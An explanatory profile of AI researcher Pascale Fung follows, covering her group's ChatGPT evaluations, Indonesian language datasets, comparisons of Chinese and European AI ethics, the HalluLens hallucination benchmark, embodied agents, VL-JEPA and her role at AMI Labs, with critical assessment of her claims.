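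The headline result was that ChatGPT answered 63.41% of reasoning questions correctly. The paper gives the mathematics score as 7 out of 30 in the text but 13 out of 30 in a table. The table is probably right, because its results add up to 402 correct answers out of 634, which is 63.41%. That total counts 60 logic questions twice, once for each style of prompt. Counting only the results from the better prompt would raise the average to about 67%.

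The group also tested translation, with native speakers judging 30 sentences in each direction.

| Language | Correct into English | Correct from English |
|---|---|---|
| French | 29 | 25 |
| Indonesian | 28 | 19 |
| Chinese | 24 | 14 |
| Korean | 22 | 12 |
| Sundanese | 9 | 0 |
| Javanese | 7 | 6 |

ChatGPT was better at understanding languages than writing them, especially languages with non-Latin scripts. It correctly classified Javanese sentences as positive or negative 78% of the time, but never identified the language as Javanese.

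Bang and colleagues used the survey's two categories to examine hallucination in ChatGPT. They found that it rarely contradicted a source but often added information that could not be confirmed from the source. It also failed to answer truthfully about 35% of the time on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

Follow-up requests improved ChatGPT's answers. In one test, the researchers asked it to draw 50 national flags by writing code, then told it to fix the errors. The share of perfect flags rose from 4% to 12% and then 24% over three rounds. Its summaries tended to be too long, and asking for shorter ones improved them.

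These numbers describe one model from that winter. When the group tested GPT-4 in October 2023, it did about as well as ChatGPT on most common language tasks, but was better at translation and at mathematical, spatial, inductive and multi-step reasoning. *ChatGPT Beyond English* (2023) adds support for the finding that ChatGPT was weaker in less common languages. It tested ChatGPT on seven tasks in 37 languages and found that the model generally did worse than earlier ones.

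### Data for Indonesian languages

Models probably did poorly in Javanese and Sundanese because they were trained on very little text in those languages. Fung had faced a similar shortage in the 1990s, when there were few translated texts to learn from. At CAiRE, her group helped collect data for Indonesia's languages.

Fung was one of 47 authors of *NusaCrowd* (2022), which gathers 137 datasets in Indonesian and 18 regional languages. The team checked the datasets' quality and wrote standard programs for loading 118 of them, so that researchers would not have to handle a different format for each. They then tested models on understanding text, generating it and recognising speech. Existing large language models had limited ability to write in the regional languages, which fits the ChatGPT results a few months later.

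*NusaBERT* (2024) tested a later language model for Indonesia on NusaX, the same sentiment collection that Bang and colleagues had used for ChatGPT. People translated the Indonesian texts in NusaX into 11 other languages, which makes scores easy to compare, but translations may miss words and topics that are specific to a region. *NusaBERT* also uses NusaWrites, a newer collection that covers 12 under-represented languages and has more local content and a more varied vocabulary than generic sources such as Wikipedia.

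### Chinese and European principles for AI

Fung also wanted more than one culture to shape the ethics of AI. In the South China Morning Post's report on the centre's launch, *Trilingual Hong Kong perfectly placed for artificial intelligence innovation*, she says AI "cannot be just western style" and is certainly not just Chinese style. On its website, CAiRE calls for ethical principles that take account of Asian culture and philosophy, so that companies are motivated to follow them.

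She developed this idea with Hubert Etienne, a researcher in AI ethics. The first version of their paper, *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021), begins with the concern that the many new codes of AI ethics look alike and seem to assume a consensus. In the published version (2022), Fung and Etienne compare principles from a Chinese government committee with those of the European Commission's expert group and argue that similar words conceal different ideas.

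*Can China and Europe find common ground on AI ethics?* (Fung, 2021) is a shorter account for the public. Both documents call for fairness, privacy, safety and transparency, but the European document sets requirements to protect individuals from harm, while the Chinese document describes goals for improving society. Under the European requirements AI "must be fair", while under the Chinese principles developers should eliminate prejudice "as much as possible". Fung connects the European approach to Kant's ethics of duty and the Chinese approach to the Confucian value of harmony.

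The difference has its clearest practical effect on privacy. European rules protect personal data from both companies and the state, while the Chinese principles restrict companies but leave the state full access. Fung writes that Chinese citizens readily accept this because they trust their government, which she traces to Confucian respect for the heads of state and family. She does not say whether the practice is right.

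On safety, she contrasts the European demand for a fallback plan with the Chinese aim of continuous improvement. She attributes some of this difference to fiction, which portrays robots as companions in China and as rebels in Western films such as *The Matrix*. She concludes hopefully that AI researchers everywhere share a scientific training, that both documents support the UN's development goals, and that the two sets of principles could complement each other if countries adopted them together.

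One objection is that this makes each side too uniform. In a paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues argue that claims of an East–West divide ignore differences within each region and often lack evidence. They suggest that the view of Chinese privacy law as lax may be out of date, because Beijing had banned 100 apps for violations. That example does little to weaken Fung's claim that China is strict with companies and lenient with the state.

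Her contrast between Chinese optimism and Western fear is easier to dispute. *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* examines articles on the social network WeChat and finds that about two thirds of the authors cited American or European sources. They often cited Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the danger of losing control of AI. Some academic authors discussed how to apply the EU's guidelines in Chinese schools and healthcare. A single committee's document is also a small sample, since *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* counts three comprehensive sets of government-backed principles.

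The divide looks less fixed in Fung's own account of Chinese history, in which reformers in 1919 rejected Confucius in favour of "Mr. Science" and "Mr. Democracy". This fits the argument of *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (2025) that ethical values often emerge from contact between cultures rather than simply existing in each beforehand.

The comparison is strongest as a reading of two documents, because "must" and "as much as possible" are different standards. Tracing them to Confucius, Kant or science fiction is more speculative, and neither document can show how a government behaves. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, from MERICS, a German research institute on China, advises European policymakers to treat Beijing's statements on AI ethics with great caution and to oppose its use of AI for surveillance.

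### Policy roles

Fung has belonged to the World Economic Forum's Global Future Councils, which are groups of expert advisers, since 2016. Since 2017 she has been a member of the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, where she represents HKUST. HKUST's *Professor Pascale Fung* also lists her as a member of two other groups:

- the IEEE working group on a recommended practice for how organisations should govern AI
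- the expert network of the UN's advisory body on AI governance

As CAiRE's director, Fung signed the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI. According to a 2018 conference biography, she was also an expert adviser to a UN panel on autonomous weapons, and the EU and the governments of Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, among others, had invited her to advise them.

Her influence on policy is harder to establish. ICML's announcement says she influences policy through her roles with the UN advisory body and the World Economic Forum, but gives no example. It also blurs the difference between belonging to the UN body's expert network and sitting on the body itself. The biographies show that she took part, but none identifies a recommendation she wrote, a clause she added to the IEEE standard or a government decision that followed her advice.

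## What did she do at Meta FAIR, and what does she do at AMI Labs?

Fung was still directing CAiRE when she began working with technology companies again. According to HKUST, she advised Meta on responsible AI in 2022 and was a visiting researcher at Google in 2023. She then became a senior director at Meta FAIR, where she led research on AI agents and "physical and mental world modeling", according to Rise of AI's *Pascale Fung, PhD*.

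The dates of Fung's job at Meta are uncertain, and her own web page gives neither the dates nor her reason for leaving. Her papers carried a Meta affiliation by April 2025 and still did that December. By May 2026 she was speaking for AMI Labs, according to AI Week's programme entry *Towards AI that understands the Real World* (2026). ICML's speaker biography says she turned to world models after studying how hallucination limits generative models, but she made that change while still at Meta.

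### HalluLens

In the 2022 hallucination survey, her group judged whether a text was hallucinated by comparing it with its source, but a chatbot answering from memory often has no source. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), with Fung as last author, therefore treats the training data as the source. It defines extrinsic hallucinations as those inconsistent with the training data, and intrinsic hallucinations as those inconsistent with the text the user supplied.

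As in the survey, hallucinating is different from being wrong. If a model whose training data ends in September 2023 says the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo, its answer is out of date after the Paris Games, but it isn't a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. If a user supplies a document that says the 2024 Games took place on Mars and asks where the document says they were held, answering "Paris" is a hallucination because it contradicts the document, even though the Games were really in Paris.

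The drawback is that outsiders rarely know what is in a model's training data. Bang and colleagues assume it includes Wikipedia, and use three tests:

- **PreciseWikiQA** has 5,000 short factual questions drawn from Wikipedia pages.
- **LongWiki** has 250 prompts that call for at least a paragraph. A program splits each answer into separate claims and checks them against Wikipedia.
- **NonExistentRefusal** asks about invented things, such as an animal called *Penapis lusitanica*. A model should decline to describe them.

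A program writes new questions for each evaluation, so a model can't simply memorise the answers. These are the results for five of the 13 models, in percent:

| Model | Refused to answer | Wrong when it answered | Correct overall | Described invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4 | 45 | 53 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57 | 27 | 32 | 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20 | 50 | 40 | 41 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 57 | 56 | 19 | 37 |
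| Mistral 7B | 8 | 81 | 17 | 86 |

The first three columns of figures are for PreciseWikiQA. Out of 100 questions, GPT-4o got about 53 right and 43 wrong. Llama 3.1 405B got 32 right and 12 wrong, because it declined to answer the rest. Which is better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

A Llama model judged the answers, and its judgments matched people's about 95% of the time. Meta's own Llama 3.1 405B did best on the invented things, but it was also used to invent some of them. That can't be the whole explanation, because it also did best on names made by mixing entries from biological and drug databases. The models are now old, but the tests are still in use. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses all three and describes the assumption about Wikipedia as a documented approximation.

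### Agents with a body

Fung's broader plan at Meta is in a paper with 20 co-authors, first released in June 2025. Fung, Bachrach and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI Agents*, describe AI systems that have a visual, virtual or physical form and can act on their surroundings. They discuss three kinds:

- virtual agents, such as an avatar that offers emotional support or a character in a game
- wearable agents, such as smart glasses that guide someone through a recipe
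- robots that do household jobs, care for the elderly or help after a disaster

All of them need to perceive their surroundings, predict what will happen and choose an action. For a robot, the loop works like this:

1. Turn the camera image into a representation of the current state.
2. Use a physical world model to predict where each possible series of actions would lead.
3. Give each predicted outcome a cost, such as its distance from the goal.
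4. Carry out only the first action of the cheapest series.
5. Look again and repeat.

In one robot system they describe, the planner looks for the actions $a_1,\dots,a_T$ that minimise

$$\lVert \hat{s}_T - s_{\text{goal}} \rVert_1,$$

where $\hat{s}_T$ is the predicted representation after the last action, $s_{\text{goal}}$ is the representation of the goal, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between them. Planning like this takes more computation than repeating a learned response, but Fung and colleagues expect it to work better in unfamiliar situations.

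An agent that helps people also needs a *mental* world model, which represents a person's beliefs, goals, intentions and emotions. If someone wrongly thinks their keys are in a drawer, the agent should predict that they will look there. The mental model extends the "empathy module" that Fung proposed in 2015, which estimated only emotion.

Memory is the least developed part. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, its working memory grows with every exchange until it becomes too large, and an external database has to store everything. The paper proposes an "episodic memory" that would compress each user's history and grow more slowly than the interaction.

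In the paper, Fung and her colleagues name two main ethical concerns. The first is privacy and security, because smart glasses pick up what their wearer sees and hears, including other people's conversations. Processing the sound on the device would help, but storing a lasting memory of each user would give an intruder more to steal. The second is anthropomorphism, or treating machines as human. The researchers cite studies, some from Fung's own group, in which giving an agent a body or face increased users' trust. This is dangerous if people come to trust the system more than it deserves. Meta sells smart glasses, so it has a commercial interest in this research.

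### JEPA and VL-JEPA

Many of these plans depend on a good way to predict the future. A generative model learns to reproduce the exact words or pixels of the right answer $Y$, so its training loss compares its output with that answer, $D(\hat{Y}, Y)$. A joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which LeCun proposed in 2022, turns the answer into an embedding $S_Y$, a list of numbers representing its content. Its loss compares the predicted embedding with the real one, $D(\hat{S}_Y, S_Y)$.

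*VL-JEPA* (Chen, Shukor and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking what will happen if someone flips a light switch down. "The lamp is turned off" and "room will go dark" are both right but have no words in common. A model that predicts words has to learn both answers, while a JEPA model only has to predict one small region of the embedding space if the two answers have similar embeddings.

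This loss has a useless solution. If every answer gets the same embedding, the prediction is always perfect and the model has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. VL-JEPA, which Fung signed as last author, avoids it with a loss called InfoNCE. In its standard form, for a batch of $N$ examples, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(\hat{s}_i \cdot s_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\hat{s}_i \cdot s_j/\tau)},$$

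where $\hat{s}_i$ is the predicted embedding for example $i$, $s_j$ is the embedding of answer $j$, and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between them. The loss is low only if each prediction is closer to its own answer than to the others. In an invented batch of two with $\tau=1$, a similarity of 1 to the right answer and 0 to the wrong one gives a loss of about 0.31. If all the embeddings collapse to one point, the loss rises to $\ln 2$, about 0.69. VL-JEPA also applies the loss in reverse, matching each answer to its prediction.

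VL-JEPA has four parts. A vision encoder turns video frames into embeddings, and a predictor combines these with a question to predict the answer's embedding. A text encoder supplies the correct answer's embedding during training. A small decoder turns the prediction into words, but only when text is needed. To classify a video, the system can skip the decoder and pick the label whose embedding is nearest the predicted one.

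Chen and colleagues used the same data and vision encoder to train a version of VL-JEPA and a model that predicts words. After 15 million examples, VL-JEPA scored 14.8 on a standard measure of caption quality, compared with 7.1 for the other model. The right label was among VL-JEPA's top five 41.0% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the other model. VL-JEPA also had about half as many trainable parameters. The researchers say that only the prediction task differed, but VL-JEPA's targets came from a text encoder that was already trained to represent meaning, which may explain some of its advantage.

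The full model, with 1.6 billion parameters, had more mixed results:

| Test | VL-JEPA | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying videos, average of 8 datasets | 52.5% | 44.7% |
| Finding a video from a description, average of 8 datasets | 63.7% | 58.1% |
| WorldPrediction, choosing the action that explains a change | 65.7% | 57.0% |
| GQA, questions about images | 61.5% | 66.6% |
| POPE, naming objects that aren't there | 85.7% | 87.5% |
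| POPEv2, a newer version of POPE | 86.3% | 91.3% |

The first two rows show results before fine-tuning on labelled tasks. VL-JEPA was strongest on videos where movement matters, and weaker where the appearance of a scene is enough to find the answer.

For live video, the idea is to update the embedding constantly and produce text only when it changes. On 218 recordings averaging six minutes, a description every 2.85 seconds on average worked as well as one every second. But the program chose those moments by dividing up the complete recording, which isn't available when smart glasses are processing live video.

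### AMI Labs

In November 2025, LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg that he was leaving Meta (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). His new company, AMI Labs, is headquartered in Paris, where Fung works. LeCun is executive chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun, who co-founded the health company Nabla, runs daily operations. Fung and LeCun are co-founders, but the full list of founders is unclear. In an announcement published by French Tech Journal, a new employee names Fung, Saining Xie, Michael Rabbat and others as colleagues but doesn't say who founded the company.

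In March 2026 AMI Labs announced that it had raised $1.03 billion. SiliconANGLE reports that Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Jeff Bezos's investment company jointly led the round, that Nvidia and Samsung were among the other investors, and that the company was then worth $3.5 billion. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) gives $3.5 billion as the value before the investment, which would make the company worth about $4.5 billion afterwards.

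The company hopes to sell world models for robotics, healthcare and industrial design, including aircraft parts. In early June 2026 it had no product and about a dozen staff, according to Tech Times.

As Chief Research and Innovation Officer, Fung has continued her work on agents for wearable devices. Her team has released Action100M, a collection of labelled videos of human actions, and is organising a workshop and competition on wearable AI for ECCV 2026, a computer vision conference. 雷峰网's edited Chinese transcript of her ICML talk, *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*, describes these activities. Its introduction credits Fung and LeCun's team with V-JEPA, an earlier video model, but she was not one of that paper's eight authors. She co-authored the papers on VL-JEPA, Action100M and the WorldPrediction benchmark.

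### The case against language models

On 7 July 2026, Fung gave the first invited talk of ICML's main programme. She began with a goal by the footballer Kylian Mbappé, who looked around the pitch, moved away from the net to make space and decided to pass. In her view, a world model makes this kind of prediction to help choose the next action. Smart glasses would need one to show a visitor how to buy a ticket from an unfamiliar machine in the Paris metro.

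She argued that language models are poorly suited to this because they learn about the world second-hand, from what people have written. They can repeat a physics textbook but can't predict the forces in a real scene. She also called hallucination both a flaw and a feature of generative models. It is more dangerous in a robot than in text a reader can ignore, because a robot that acts on a false prediction may hit something.

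Her slides compared people with general-purpose AI models on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | People | Best general model shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPhy | physical reasoning and control in simulations | 64.7% | 41.2% |
| IntPhys 2 | recognising physically impossible events | nearly perfect | 55.6% |
| PhysBench | questions about objects and their movement | 95.9% | under 52% |
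| PAI-Bench | questions about videos, including robotics and driving | 93.2% | about 65% |
| WorldPrediction | choosing and ordering actions | nearly perfect | at most 50% |

These gaps are large, but they are weak evidence about the models of 2026. One of the models on the slides was GPT-4o, from 2024, and a particular model's low score doesn't prove that its architecture can never do the task. The WorldPrediction figure also differs from those in her own papers, where Fung and colleagues report 57% for choosing an action and 38% for choosing a sequence. JEPA models did better than the general models on IntPhys 2, but still worse than people.

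The claim about second-hand learning is most convincing for models trained only on text, but several of the models in her comparison also learn from images or video. VL-JEPA also gets much of its knowledge second-hand, because it learns from captions and its predictor started out as layers of Meta's language model Llama. Developers also train models for more than fluent text. According to the abstract of her ICML talk, *Towards AI Agents In the Real World*, imitation and reinforcement learning drove recent progress in AI agents.

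Some of Fung's own results count against her argument about hallucination. The models tested in *HalluLens* were all generative, yet the share of questions about invented things that they answered by describing those things ranged from 7% to 86%. How developers build and train a model evidently matters a great deal. Avoiding generation doesn't remove the problem either. VL-JEPA did worse than generative models of about two billion parameters on POPE and POPEv2, which test whether a model reports objects that aren't in a picture.

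She is right that mistakes can be more serious in a robot, but this also applies to a robot that uses JEPA. VL-JEPA chose the wrong action about a third of the time on WorldPrediction. The risk is a reason to check a plan before carrying it out, whatever kind of model produced it. Fung and her colleagues suggest a similar check for robots, in which a world model and a scoring model could detect a likely failure and trigger a new plan.

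### Generative world models or JEPA?

The main alternative is a world model that generates images, video or 3D scenes. Fung says that JEPA models can be smaller, faster and less sensitive to noise because they don't have to get every pixel right. Fei-Fei Li, whose company World Labs builds generative world models, makes a case for them in an essay that 凤凰网 published in Chinese translation as *李飞飞最新万字长文* (2026).

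Li divides world models into renderers that produce images, simulators that represent the physical state of a scene, and planners that choose actions. She agrees with part of Fung's criticism, since a video can look beautiful and still break the laws of physics. Li proposes building better simulators. Architects and film-makers need a world they can see and inspect, and robots can practise in one where crashes do no damage. She also points to early research that builds on a video generator to predict both what will happen and what a robot should do. If what a model learns about a cup helps it draw, simulate and pick up the cup, learning to generate images may not be wasted effort.

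Li's essay doesn't show that this works better than JEPA. She acknowledges that 3D training data is scarce, that generated objects can have the wrong size or pass through themselves, and that nearly all recent robot demonstrations took place in carefully controlled laboratories.

JEPA discards detail, which helps only if the detail doesn't matter. A small crack in a cup, for example, may matter to a robot about to fill it. Fung and colleagues accept that the method depends on how well its representation captures the causes that matter for the task. Chen and colleagues note that JEPA-style models that predict the effects of actions have worked mainly in narrow settings, such as mazes and moving objects with a robot arm. Predicting further ahead is also hard. When VL-JEPA predicted the next action in kitchen videos, its score for including the right one among five guesses fell from 34.2% at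 one second ahead to 11.7% at ten seconds.

Tech Times reports that two May 2026 preprints from LeCun's research circle presented a formal proof about JEPA and a benchmark on which current world models were brittle. The proof's guarantees depend heavily on how researchers train the model.

Chen and colleagues say generative models are better than VL-JEPA at reasoning, using tools and acting as agents, and they don't present VL-JEPA as a replacement. Of the comparisons here, their controlled one comes closest to being fair, but it tested VL-JEPA against a model that generated words rather than video, and neither model had to control a robot.
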